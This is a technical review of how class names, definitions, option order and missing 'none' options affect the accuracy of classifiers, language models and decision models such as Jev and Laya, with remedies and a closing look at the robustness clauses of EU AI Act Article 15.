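Chu, Stratos and Gimpel (2020), in *Unsupervised Label Refinement Improves Dataless Text Classification*, tried many sets of class names on the same messages. Their classifier turns the message and each class name into separate lists of numbers and picks the name whose list is closest to the message's. They illustrate the effect of changing the names with six sets for the four AG News topics.

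| World | Sports | Business | Technology | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| world politics | sports | business and finance | science and technology | 71.6 |
| world | sports | business | science technology | 69.9 |
| world news | sports | finance | science | 68.8 |
| international | health | finance | technology | 55.9 |
| world | health and sports | commerce | science technology | 55.0 |
| world news | health | business | science and technology | 49.9 |

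Most of the range of almost 22 points comes from giving a class a wrong or partly wrong name, such as "health" for "sports". Among the three sets that keep "sports" unchanged, accuracy varies by less than 3 points. A person who had only the names would also make mistakes with the sets that misname a class.

Chu and colleagues then ran the test on a larger scale, with between 240 and 3,867 sets of names per collection. They describe the names as similar in meaning, though the six examples suggest that some were not. On AG News, the better of two distance measures gave 74.0% with the official names, 69.6% with the average set and 81.9% with the best set. The same measure gave 84.6% with the official names and 79.4% with the average set on the encyclopedia entries, and 52.3% and 43.8% on Yahoo questions. The average set therefore scored between 4 and 9 points below the official names, while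 the best set for AG News scored almost 8 points above them.

They reduced the effect by using the unlabelled messages. The program assigns each message to the nearest class name, then moves each class's reference point to halfway between its name and the average of its messages. It repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In the six examples, this raised the worst set from 49.9% to 70.2% and the best from 71.6% to 78.4%. A second version uses only the classifier's probabilities for each class, so a buyer could in principle apply it to a hosted model. With the official names, its gains ranged from 0.5 to 6.8 points.

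Li and colleagues studied the question in prompted language models in 2024. Their prompt lists the class names, and the model replies with one. They mainly used stance classification, where the model judges whether a text supports or opposes a claim, because many pairs of words can name these classes, such as "agree" and "disagree" or "pro" and "con". They collected synonyms from WordNet and a language model, removed unsuitable ones by hand, and tested two versions of Llama and one of Flan-T5 on nine collections.

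The gap in F1 between the best and worst sets of names exceeded 0.1 for every model on every collection. In one case, Llama 3.1 scored 0.90 with the best set and 0.30 with the worst. Models chose some names for nearly every text. When the names for one collection were "support", "deny" and "neither", Flan-T5 tended to answer "support" regardless of the text. The prompt listed every option, so competition from unlisted synonyms can't easily explain this.

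The gap between the best and worst sets of names grows as testers try more sets, so it overstates the likely effect of a single renaming. The variances that Li and colleagues report correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.03 to 0.11. In 17 of the 27 combinations of model and collection, the sets of synonyms scored higher on average than the official names. Renaming raised some scores and lowered others, which is a reason to count changed answers as well as lost accuracy.

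Other changes to the list usually mattered less. Reordering the names had little effect on average, though it could lower a well-performing set's score by more than 0.2. Expanding "agree" into "agree with the claim" also had little effect on average, but it lowered Llama 3's score by more than 0.2 on one collection and raised Llama 3.1's by 0.2 on another, so lengthening a bad name does not reliably fix it.

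Li and colleagues also tried to choose names without labelled messages. They found that better names tended to go with fewer extreme values in the model's last layer, so their method runs 100 unlabelled messages through the model with each set of names and keeps the set that produces the fewest. This raised Llama 3's F1 on one collection from 0.55 to 0.77, but the chosen names sometimes did worse than the official ones, and the method needs access to the model's internal values. For a given model, the chosen names carried over well between stance collections, and "endorse" and "deny" ranked first for Llama 3 on all of them. Different models often got different names, so a company that switches models can't rely on the names it chose for the old one.

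The newest models in these experiments date from 2024, and most have fewer than 15 billion parameters. The measured losses may not apply to the decision models of 2026, which receive a class name and its definition together and may weight them unequally.

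## Class name or definition: renaming tests on the decision models of 2026

When a class's name and definition agree, a correct answer doesn't show which of them a decision model relied on. A tester can find out by changing the names and leaving the definitions alone, but few researchers did this at first. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release. A name test applied to 27 of them, but only *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun and Xu, 2026) had run one.

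### Exchanging the definitions of "yes" and "no"

Sun and Xu used 1,200 two-way decisions of the kind that office software makes, such as whether an invoice matches an order or a security alert is genuine. Each request defined the classes "yes" and "no". They sent it once as written and once with the two definitions swapped, so that "no" meant a genuine alert. A model that follows the definitions should then answer "no" to a genuine alert, which the tester translates back and counts as the same decision.

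Laya, an open decision model with 421 million parameters, had a flip rate of 76.9% when the class names "yes" and "no" were swapped. Swapping "0" and "1" changed only 6.5% of its answers, so the difference of 70.4 points (95% interval 67.6 to 73.1) is due to the words "yes" and "no". With those words swapped, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, fell from 87.2% to 28.4%. Laya mostly picked the class with the fitting name and the wrong definition, since a model that was only unsure would have scored near 50%.

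The effect appeared in all four kinds of decision, with flip rates of 56.7% to 92.7% for yes/no and at most 11.3% for 0/1. Other pairs of opposites, such as "rejected" and "accepted", averaged 46% to 50%, though single results ranged from 12% to 92%. When the names were random strings such as "xg6a6" and "e97ce", the flip rate fell to the level of 0/1 and accuracy didn't suffer. Such strings are about as close to unseen class names as a tester can get, so unfamiliarity did not cause the harm here.

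On Jev, the exchange changed 32.5% of the answers under yes/no and about 2% under either neutral pair. Its re-send rate was at most 1.3%. Balanced accuracy fell from 71.3% to 51.6%, close to guessing. A developer who knew about the problem could correct most of Laya's answers by inverting them, but this wouldn't help with Jev.

These requests contradict themselves, and a person might get them wrong too. Few developers would write "no" next to the definition of a genuine alert. The 32.5% indicates how strongly a class name can influence the answer when it conflicts with the definition, but it does not estimate Jev's error rate on sensible requests.

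### Rules that only the definition contains

Azizi and colleagues also tested requests without contradictions. They used three versions of Laya and another open model, Von, on 833 messages from three public collections, one about sentiment and two about whether one sentence follows from another. One version, Laya-TD, got 84.9% right with names and definitions and 85.6% with names alone. When the classes were called A and B, it got 79.7% right with definitions and 56.9% without them. Laya-TD seems able to use a definition but has little need for one when the name already indicates the answer.

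On tasks like these, the class name usually indicates the answer. Azizi and colleagues therefore built PolicyBench, a set of artificial support tickets on which it doesn't. A program generates each ticket from six attributes, such as the customer's plan. One class's definition states a rule about these attributes, for example that the customer is on the Enterprise plan and wants a refund, and the other's states the opposite. The class names, "escalate" and "hold", don't indicate the rule. The program computes the correct class from the attributes, so there are no labelling errors, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent for two versions of Laya, for Von, and for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model that scores the class names as possible continuations of the prompt.

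| Class names | Laya-TD | Laya-EN | Von | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "escalate" and "hold" | 74.2 | 79.1 | 85.2 | 78.9 |
| A and B | 89.3 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 90.9 |
| "escalate" and "hold", exchanged | 83.6 | 53.0 | 85.2 | 83.5 |
| "escalate" and "hold", no definitions | 56.9 | 52.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Replacing the meaningful class names with letters raised Laya-TD's accuracy by 15.1 points, even though no name had contradicted its definition. With the meaningful names, Laya-TD gave 63.4% of the tickets the same answer it gave to an empty ticket. With letters, that share fell to 52.4%, close to the roughly 50% expected of a perfect classifier. This suggests that the meaningful names had reduced the ticket's influence on the answer. The effect of swapping "escalate" and "hold" is harder to predict, since it improved Laya-TD's accuracy but reduced Laya-EN's almost to chance.

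An earlier version of PolicyBench defined the second class as "none of the above applies". Swapping which letter carried the rule then changed Laya-TD's accuracy by 6.6 points. Laya-TD had favoured the more specific definition, but anyone building such a test could mistake this for a preference for one letter. After Azizi and colleagues replaced the catch-all with an explicit negation of the rule, the difference shrank to 0.2 points.

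### Adding the name and taking it away

Von's accuracy never changes with the names because its code writes only each class's definition into the model's input and uses the name afterwards to label the answer. Laya's code writes each class into the input as "name: definition". Azizi and colleagues changed only the expression that writes this text in each program, without changing the trained networks.

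After the class names were removed from the input, all three versions of Laya gave the same answers whatever the classes were called. On the three ordinary tasks, Laya-TD's accuracy when each class appeared under another class's name rose from 13.6% to 80.7%. Adding the names to Von's input lowered its accuracy under such mismatched names from 85.1% to 22.8%. With the names in its input, Von also scored 3.3 points higher on PolicyBench with letters as class names than with "escalate" and "hold". Because each comparison uses a single trained network, differences in training cannot explain these results.

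Leaving out the class names lowered Laya-TD's accuracy on the ordinary tasks from 84.9% to 80.7%, because the names in those tasks are informative, but raised it on PolicyBench from 74.2% to 89.1%. If the caller hasn't written any definitions, Von can only guess.

Sun and Xu attribute the effect to the constrained decision head, the last part of the model, which limits the answer to the listed classes. Azizi and colleagues dispute this, and their evidence is good. Qwen2.5-7B has no such head but gained 12.0 points from neutral names, and the change to Laya's input removed the effect while the head was still in place. Tang and Zheng likewise see the effect as a new case of the sensitivity to label words known from earlier classifiers.

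The input can't be the whole explanation, though. Open-Jev, a third open model, also receives both names and definitions. On a larger set of 1,800 decisions, Sun and Xu's exchange of "yes" and "no" changed 19.5% of Open-Jev's answers and 80.5% of Laya's. Open-Jev scores a class by averaging over all the tokens of its name and definition, so a one-word name may have little effect on the score. But the two models also differ in their underlying networks and training, and averaging doesn't explain why exchanging A and B changed 26.0% of Open-Jev's answers, more than exchanging "yes" and "no" did.

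Training can weaken the effect even if the names stay in the input. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) moved each name to another class's definition in 951 artificial questions. A version of Laya they trained further in the usual way chose the class with the right name and the wrong definition in 58.8% of cases. Adding training examples with renamed classes reduced this to 10.9%. Examples that used only neutral names hardly helped (51.6%), but examples with names attached to the wrong definitions reduced the rate to 6.8%. The benefit carried over only partly to kinds of question absent from training, where the rate was 27.3%, compared with 68.2% for a model trained without renamed examples.

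Khan and colleagues also found where the name enters the decision. Laya's input has a marker before each class, and the network's output at that marker becomes the class's score. On a sample of 320 questions, they blocked the flow of information from each name to its marker in four of the network's 28 layers. The rate of following the name fell from 66.9% to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking the flow from the definition instead made the models trained on renamed examples follow the name again. The names still influenced these models' decisions, but after the training the definitions had more influence.

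These results are consistent with a name having an effect only if it reaches the network, and with the network's design and training determining how large the effect is. Jev's code is closed, but it responds to the yes/no exchange, so the names must reach it in some form.

### The two-call test

A caller can test for the effect without access to code or labelled messages. Azizi and colleagues suggest sending the same question twice with different class names and unchanged definitions, then comparing the probabilities for each definition. If they are identical, the model ignores the names, so the definitions have to be complete. If they differ, the names influence the decision.

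Two calls to a hosted model, one with the original class names and one with new names, are too few to show whether the names affect its answers. When Sun and Xu sent Jev identical requests twice, at most 36.3% of the probabilities repeated exactly, so most pairs of replies would differ even if Jev ignored the names. The tester has to rename the classes for many messages and check whether the predicted class changes more often than it does when identical requests are re-sent.

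Agreement between the two replies can also mislead, because a model that can't do the task may give nearly the same answer every time. On PolicyBench, Llama-3.1-8B chose a single class for 98.6% of the tickets when the class names were letters. A model that ignores names can also misread other parts of a request. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, Von's probabilities hardly changed, so its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 26.3%.

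If the names do matter, the best remedy depends on where the rule is. For Laya-TD on PolicyBench, the options compare as follows:

- Calling the classes A and B raised accuracy from 74.2% to 89.3%. On the ordinary tasks, it cost 5.2 points.
- An instruction to ignore the names added 1.4 points.
- Dividing each probability by the one the model gives for an empty message, a correction known as contextual calibration, added 3.9 points. For Von, the same correction reduced accuracy to 50%, because the empty request still contains the definitions and the division removes their influence.
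- Asking once with the original names and once with letters, and setting aside the tickets on which the answers differed, left 81% of the tickets with an accuracy of 89.2%.

The last option suits a caller who has to keep the original names, for example because other software depends on them.

### Neutral names and contradictory names

Jev looks much more robust in another study. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, sent the same requests to decision models and language models in many equivalent forms. Clef and Kev-27B are open decision models trained from the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and GPT-6 Luna Decisions is OpenAI's decision model built on GPT-6 Luna. The main task was to classify 3,481 rows from ten tables, for example by predicting from a donor's history whether they will give blood again. The table gives flip rates in percent.

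| Change to the request | Jev | Clef | Kev-27B | GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (re-send rate) | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Names replaced by letters | 6.4 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 7.6 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Names replaced by synonyms | 7.6 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 24.0 | 21.7 |
| Classes in reverse order | 5.9 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 22.7 | 13.6 | 26.8 |
| Definitions deleted | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 9.3 | – | – |

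Renaming or reordering the classes changed 2% to 8% of the decisions of Jev, Clef and Kev-27B, and 14% to 30% of those of the two open language models. For Jev, most of this is noise, since replacing the class names with letters changed only 1.7 percentage points more of its decisions than sending the same request again. GPT-6 Luna Decisions always gave the same decisions when requests were repeated, so its slightly higher rates are due entirely to the renaming. Using letters changed between 8% and 17% of its decisions, depending on the task.

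Part of the gap between decision models and language models on the row task arose because the language models received no definitions, so renaming a class altered the only description of it they had. Both kinds of model received definitions in a second task, which was to check 2,000 claims against tables. Replacing class names with letters changed about 2% of the decisions of Jev, Clef and Kev-27B, 3.2% of Qwen's and 4.2% of Llama's. The decision models still did better, but by one or two points instead of twenty. Missing definitions can't explain the whole gap, because reversing the order also changed far more of the language models' decisions than the decision models' on the row task.

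Sun and Xu's 32.5% for Jev doesn't conflict with these small numbers, because Zhang and colleagues never paired a class name with a conflicting definition. The definitions alone, with letters replacing the names, are enough for most of Jev's decisions on these tables, and so are the names alone. Experiments of this kind can't show which one determines the decision when the two disagree.

The table gives Laya-TD's accuracy in percent, allowing a direct comparison of neutral and contradictory names. The results for the ordinary tasks and PolicyBench come from Azizi and colleagues, and those for the artificial questions come from Khan and colleagues. The other two rows come from Sun and Xu, whose yes/no figures are balanced accuracy.

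| Test | Original names | Neutral names | Contradictory names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary tasks | 84.9 | 79.7 | 13.6 |
| Yes/no workflow decisions | 87.2 | 83.7 | 28.4 |
| Artificial questions | 71.2 | 69.8 | 36.8 |
| Questions with 3 to 16 classes | 56.4 | 27.8 | 15.5 |
| PolicyBench | 74.2 | 89.3 | 83.6 |

In the top three rows, neutral names cause 4% to 7% of the loss that contradictory names cause. On tasks like these, the large losses come almost entirely from contradiction, and a buyer who only renames "billing" to "B" should expect results closer to those of the tabular study. Jev fits this pattern, since neutral names changed about 2% of its answers and yes/no names changed 32.5% in the same experiment.

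The other two rows are exceptions. On questions with up to 16 classes, neutral names cause 70% of the loss. One such question was about the output of a short program. Laya correctly chose the class named "0", defined as "The exact integer result is 0", with a probability of 50.4%. When Sun and Xu moved the name "0" to the definition with −17, Laya chose that class instead. Sun and Xu treat the multi-class results as only a rough indication, since Laya often failed even with the original names. On PolicyBench, neutral names improve the results. Azizi and colleagues didn't test Jev, so its behaviour is still unknown when only the definition contains the rule, which is when a company most needs the model to follow the definition.

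The difference between neutral and contradictory names also matters for confidence thresholds. Zhang and colleagues found that rewrites mostly change decisions that were already close. On the row task, a decision that flipped had a lower original probability than one that didn't in 82% to 87% of comparisons, depending on the decision model, so a threshold would send many of the decisions that flip to a person. But with contradictory names, a threshold would tend to accept wrong answers before right ones. Laya-TD's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 81% of comparisons with the original names, but in only 24% when the names contradicted the definitions.

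### The order of the classes

With neutral names and 16 classes, Laya's accuracy was 14.1%, exactly the share of questions whose correct class was listed first. Laya may always have chosen the first class. According to *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), Jev's documentation reports a tendency to choose the first option.

GPT-6 Luna Decisions also has a strong tendency to choose the class listed first. Reversing the list changed 23% of its row classifications, 12% of its fact checks and 22% of its anomaly-detection decisions. Between 92% and 100% of the changed answers moved to the class that now came first. Even among row classifications with a probability of at least 0.8, 14% changed. Clef's program sorts the classes before the model receives them, so the caller's order has no effect.

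*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of option order on harder material, using 1,700 examination questions with 4 to 32 options each. Two versions of Jev, twelve open models of the same type and six language models answered every question with its options in the original order, in reverse and in six random orders. Each option kept its name and text. Jev 1.13 got 855 questions right in the original order (a clean accuracy of 50.3%) and 624 right in all eight orders (a robust accuracy of 36.7%). Jev 1.14 had a clean accuracy of 50.6% and a robust accuracy of 36.5%.

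Ordinary accuracy barely reflected this effect, varying by only about 1.5 points between orders. When Song and colleagues reversed the options for Jev 1.14, 113 right answers became wrong, 120 wrong answers became right, and 176 moved from one wrong option to another. That is a flip rate of 24%, but the number of right answers rose by only seven. The rate is probably higher than the 5.9% in the tabular study because the lists were longer and the questions harder, which leaves more decisions close enough to flip.

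Repeating the same request cannot replace this test. The twelve open models chose the same option in all eight identical requests for 92% to 100% of the questions, but 23% to 64% of their initially right answers became wrong in at least one of the other orders. Four of the six language models kept more of their right answers than Jev did, so the design of a decision model does not by itself protect against such errors.

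A caller can reduce the effect of order by averaging the probabilities over different orders, but this takes more requests. Removing the effect completely requires every possible order, which means 24 requests for four classes and over 3.6 million for ten. *Consider, Then Choose* proposes a method called Runoff that needs fewer requests. The model first scores each class separately, so order has no effect, and the program keeps the few classes with the best scores. It then lists these in each rotation and averages the results. If it keeps three classes, this takes three list requests, however many classes there were at the start. In the tests by Song and colleagues, majority voting over eight orders brought Jev only modest gains, and even answers that were the same in all eight orders were often wrong.

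## Jargon, abbreviations, codes and missing classes

Calling a class A or B usually does little harm to a decision model's performance, provided the letter comes with a definition. But organisations also use slang, abbreviations and internal codes that they haven't explained to outsiders. In *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, Beskorovainyi (2026) measured the effect of such names on Ru-Jev, an open Russian decision model with 307 million parameters. Ru-Jev is named after Jev but has no connection with TypeSafe AI.

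The test uses 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each belonging to one of 18 classes such as weather or alarms. Beskorovainyi kept the requests the same and named the classes in ten different vocabularies. Ru-Jev chose either among all 18 classes or among the right one and four others. It gets each class's name but no separate definition. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the vocabularies and two releases of the model. The later release was trained on more varied class names.

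| Class names | Earlier, 5 classes | Later, 5 classes | Earlier, 18 classes | Later, 18 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Russian words | 95.6 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| Descriptive sentences | 93.9 | 95.8 | 84.8 | 87.8 |
| Department names | 83.5 | 86.9 | 63.2 | 73.3 |
| Office slang | 64.8 | 78.0 | 42.8 | 47.6 |
| English-derived jargon | 63.3 | 85.5 | 43.1 | 64.0 |
| Three-letter abbreviations | 40.3 | 37.9 | – | – |
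| Opaque codes | 26.5 | 27.0 | 10.4 | 14.6 |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 20.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The training data for both releases included all the ordinary words as class names, but none of the department names or descriptive sentences in exactly that form. The earlier release still lost only 12 points with department names and less than two with descriptive sentences, so a class name can be absent from training and still be easy to interpret. The codes are letter combinations with no stated meaning, so a person would also have to guess what they mean. A company that has to keep its codes could send a descriptive sentence in place of each one and convert the answer back to the code.

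### What training on several wordings changed

The later release was trained on several forms of each class name. In a related task with 60 narrower classes, these forms included the English name spelled in Cyrillic and a shortened version of that spelling. The test jargon also consists of English words in Cyrillic, and with five classes, accuracy on it rose from 63.3% to 85.5%. Three of the jargon names had appeared in the new training data, but accuracy also rose from 55.0% to 78.6% on the 11 names with no overlap, even in their opening letters. Two models trained by mistake without the Cyrillic spellings stayed at about 60% on the full jargon list, so the spellings probably caused the gain.

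The training did not usefully improve results on abbreviations and codes, even though it included shortened names. A model can learn how English words are spelled in Cyrillic and apply this to words it hasn't seen as class names, but arbitrary codes follow no rule it could learn.

It would be wrong to treat 22 points as the expected gain elsewhere.

The Cyrillic spellings were added to the training data, and the stated aim was to raise this score. Scores also vary by chance between training runs. Three models trained the earlier way scored between 55.0% and 64.8% on the 11 names, and the gain shrinks from 23.5 points to 13.8 when measured against the best of them. Beskorovainyi is also the study's only author, and he or AI assistants working on the project wrote all the vocabularies. Each kind of name has only one vocabulary of 18 strings, in one task and one language, and another company's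 slang could be much easier or harder.

### Separating a preference from a misreading

Several of the differences between the releases come mostly from one class, "qa", which covers general questions and accounts for 106 of the 1,000 requests. With slang names and all 18 classes, the earlier release chose "qa" 4 times and the later one 79 times. The later release got 48 more requests right overall: 62 more on "qa" and 14 fewer on the other classes combined. With the 17 abbreviations that had not occurred in training, the later release instead got 58 fewer requests right overall, and "qa" accounted for 52 of that loss.

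A model may choose a class too rarely because it can't connect the name with the right messages. It may also make the connection but prefer other classes whatever the message says. Adding a constant to each class's score helps to tell these apart:

p(option i) ∝ exp(sᵢ/T + bᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the score of class i for the message, T is the temperature (the constant that adjusts calibration), and bᵢ is a bias that stays the same for every message. Suppose T is 1 and a crash report scores 2.0 for billing and 1.5 for technical, while an invoice query scores 3.0 for billing and 0.5 for technical. The model labels both messages "billing". Adding a bias of 1 to technical corrects the crash report, where technical now leads 2.5 to 2.0, and leaves the invoice query with billing, which still leads 3.0 to 1.5. The model had interpreted the class name correctly, but its scores were biased toward billing.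 If technical had trailed by 0.5 on both messages, any bias large enough to correct the crash report would also have changed the invoice query to technical.

Holtzman and colleagues, working with GPT-3, divided each name's probability by the probability it receives without the message. This has the same form, with bᵢ equal to minus the logarithm of the probability without the message. Beskorovainyi instead fitted the biases on labelled requests and measured accuracy on requests left out of the fit. The table shows the later release's lead over the earlier one in percentage points.

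| Class names | Classes offered | As released | With fitted biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 5 | +22.2 | +18.2 |
| Jargon | 18 | +20.9 | +21.7 |
| Department names | 18 | +10.1 | +6.9 |
| Slang | 5 | +13.2 | +6.6 |
| Abbreviations not in training | 5 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Opaque codes | 18 | +4.2 | −2.4 |

The jargon gain therefore comes mostly from better interpretation of the text, while half the slang gain and the whole loss on abbreviations come from label preferences. Label preferences also hurt the later release on news headlines, a task that neither release was trained on. It labelled 318 headlines "politics" when only 166 were, and it trailed the earlier release by 8.4 points. Fitting label biases reduced the gap to 3.4 points.

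The correction also works on a hosted model, since the caller can multiply each returned probability by exp(bᵢ) and rescale. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, corrected Jev's answers with a few hundred labelled examples per task. On ten tasks with named classes, the score changed by between −0.3 and +8.4 points. The biases are fitted to one list of class names, so a caller who renames a class has to fit them again. They also can't raise a probability that Jev has rounded to zero. That happened to the correct class in 1.8% of their calibration requests on CLINC150, which has 150 intents.

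### More accurate, with more confident errors

With 18 classes and jargon names, the later release of Ru-Jev made 360 errors per 1,000 requests, down from 569. But errors with a probability above 0.8 rose from 79 to 109, which raised their share of all errors from 14% to 30%. Beskorovainyi attributes this to the later release being more confident in general, including when it is wrong. A company that acts on every answer above 0.8 would have acted on more wrong answers after the upgrade.

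Beskorovainyi therefore advises users to refit the temperature on their own class names. With five classes, confident errors fell along with other errors. On the 11 jargon names without overlap, confident errors fell from 110 to 62 per 1,000. A test with a short list of classes can therefore miss a problem that appears with the full list.

### Codes and house meanings in other tasks

Independent evidence on specialised names comes mainly from Šuppa and Kopčan, who replaced the classifiers in 24 published papers with Jev. One task was to match security reports to 737 attack techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. Jev received the techniques' names and descriptions and ranked the right one first in 44.0% to 54.8% of cases, depending on the collection, compared with 73.1% to 77.0% for the trained model. On a medical task with 1,154 codes, Jev's F1 was 32.9 out of 100, and the trained model's was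 54.0. Jev did better than the published method at sorting scientific papers into 53 categories with readable names, scoring 79.0% against 70.2%.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the names, because the ATT&CK and medical lists are also far longer and the trained models had learned from labelled examples. They do suggest that a description in the request doesn't fully replace learning from examples.

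Familiar words can also have a meaning specific to one dataset. In one collection of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the name literally and chose it for 85 posts, while the annotators had chosen it for 150. Šuppa and Kopčan blame unstated conventions like this for 18 of the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short, although a language model drafted these diagnoses and one author checked them. Adding sentences that state the conventions raised scores by an average of only 2.5 points. Sun and Xu found that a classifier may follow a class's name over its definition when the two conflict.

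In *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?*, Ha, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed the language of the class descriptions instead. Jev's average F1 on Vietnamese texts varied by only 0.35 points between English, Vietnamese and bilingual descriptions, though Vietnamese descriptions lowered its score on flight requests by 4.8 points. Quyet, a small open model, gained 21.1 points on one task and lost 14.2 on another when the descriptions changed from English to Vietnamese. Preferences for certain classes also appeared in this study. On one task that compares two sentences, Jev wrongly answered "neutral" in 551 of its 601 errors.

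### Longer lists

Ru-Jev scores each class separately, so if the right class outscores all 17 others, it also outscores any four of them. A longer list of classes can therefore only lower its accuracy. Going from five classes to 18 lowered the earlier release's accuracy by 7.3 points with ordinary words and 20.2 points with jargon.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* found that adding classes in Jev also shifts the odds between the classes already on the list. The list began with two classes, the right one and its strongest rival, and was extended to 255 with names from unrelated fields. On messages where both original classes were plausible, the odds between them typically shifted by a factor of about 2.8. Accuracy over all messages fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. When the other intents from the same collection were added first, and unrelated names only after those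 ran out, accuracy fell by 1.5 points. These losses are small partly because the strongest rival was on the list from the start.

Asking a separate yes/no question about each class removed the dependence on the list but lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on average. With 128 classes, accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 84.9% when all the classes were in a single list.

Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Typedbench*, found no loss for Jev on an easier task, which is to find the passage that answers a query among passages named with codes such as "p002". The benchmark generates its questions by program and computes the right answers from stated rules. Jev stayed accurate with up to 255 passages, while the accuracy of two versions of the open model Laya fell to almost zero before the list reached 100. The codes presumably didn't hurt Jev's accuracy because the request included the text of every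 passage.

### When no class on the list fits

According to *Agentic Clustering* (2026), CLINC150's test set has 4,500 requests that fit one of its intents and 1,000 that fit none. Deußer and colleagues added an option for requests that fit no intent. With this option, Jev correctly classified 92.1% of the requests that fit an intent and recognised 77.6% of those that didn't. When it chose the added option, it was right 94.1% of the time.

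Jev caught 776 out-of-scope requests, assigned another 224 to an intent, and wrongly rejected about 49 requests that did fit one. The share of rejections that were right, 94.1%, depends on the unusually large share of out-of-scope requests in the test. If 2% of a company's messages were out of scope and the error rates stayed the same, 10,000 messages would produce about 155 correct rejections and 107 false ones, so only 59% of the rejections would be right.

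The length of the list also matters. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) used keyword search to pick the 2, 5 or 10 most likely CLINC150 intents for each request and added a "none" option. Each cell shows the percentage of out-of-scope requests that the model rejected, then the percentage of requests it wrongly rejected when the right intent was on the list.

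| Model | 2 intents | 5 intents | 10 intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84.0 / 3.3 | 77.0 / 4.2 | 75.0 / 3.1 |
| Laya | 83.0 / 15.2 | 92.0 / 30.4 | 99.0 / 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 / 6.3 | 67.0 / 2.8 | 63.0 / 2.4 |

Laya catches nearly every out-of-scope request on the longest list, but only because it rejects so many requests, including almost half of the ordinary ones. Laya is the least usable of the three, but it could look like the best if a supplier quotes the detection rate without the false rejections.

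Jev has more trouble when the right class is missing from the list. In the same benchmark, when testers replaced the right intent in a list of five with a similar wrong one, Jev chose "none" for 63.7% of the requests. Sharma and colleagues removed the right team from the options for 54 support tickets, and Jev chose "none of the above" for 56% of them (sampling error about ±13 points). The open models chose it for 76% to 100%, though Laya's false rejections above are a reason for caution about its score. Without the "none of the above" option, Jev's average confidence was 0.89 on these tickets and 0.99 on tickets whose team was available. A confidence threshold of 0.85 would probably have sent many of the tickets whose team was missing to the wrong team.

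The most extreme failure involves arithmetic. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) reports that Jev picked the right result of simple sums 99% of the time when it was on the list, but chose "None" only 7% of the time when it was missing. When asked a separate yes/no question about each of the three wrong results, Jev rejected all three 99% of the time. For a task such as matching a payment to an invoice, asking a yes/no question about each candidate is therefore much safer than offering a "None" option.

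A caller can also reject a message whenever "none" receives more than a certain probability, even if another class receives more. A threshold set on one task may not carry over to another. In the benchmark with the CLINC150 shortlists, Jev's threshold of 0.06, set on encyclopedia entries, wrongly rejected 69.3% of the messages expressing emotions whose right class was on the list. The threshold fitted to the emotion messages was 1.00, which never rejects anything. On news topics, a threshold fitted to 80 labelled pairs from the same task rejected 82.5% of the messages whose right class was missing and 3.3% of those whose right class was listed.

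## What purchasing rules and standards ask about robustness

A buyer discovers most of these failures only by testing for them, so it matters what the law or the contract lets the buyer demand. A general duty, such as "the system shall be resilient to errors", leaves room for supplier and buyer to dispute whether a classifier that scores ten points lower on misspelled text is resilient. A measurable requirement specifies the alteration, the measure and the passing result. European and American rules mostly contain general duties and leave measurable requirements to whoever writes the contract.

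### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but Article 15 doesn't require them to state the level of robustness.

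Two paragraphs of Article 15 of the EU AI Act bear on misspellings, though neither mentions them. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that come from interaction with people. A customer's natural typo fits this description well. Paragraph 5 covers attacks, including "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model err. Adversarial typos belong to this category. But the paragraph refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and it is unclear whether that includes a job applicant who is entitled to submit a CV but adjusts its spelling until a classifier accepts it.

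It is less clear which requirement covers renamed classes, because the operator changes the names deliberately, so there is neither an error nor an attacker. The duty to perform consistently might apply. Even if it does, a decision model gets its class names from the caller, so its supplier can only declare an accuracy for the lists of names it has tested.

The requirement to be "as resilient as possible" also conflicts with the duty to be accurate, and Article 15 has no rule for balancing the two. For example, Jones and colleagues' encoding defence raises accuracy under attack but lowers it on clean text. Read literally, paragraph 4 favours the encoding, even though a buyer with few hostile senders would be better off without it.

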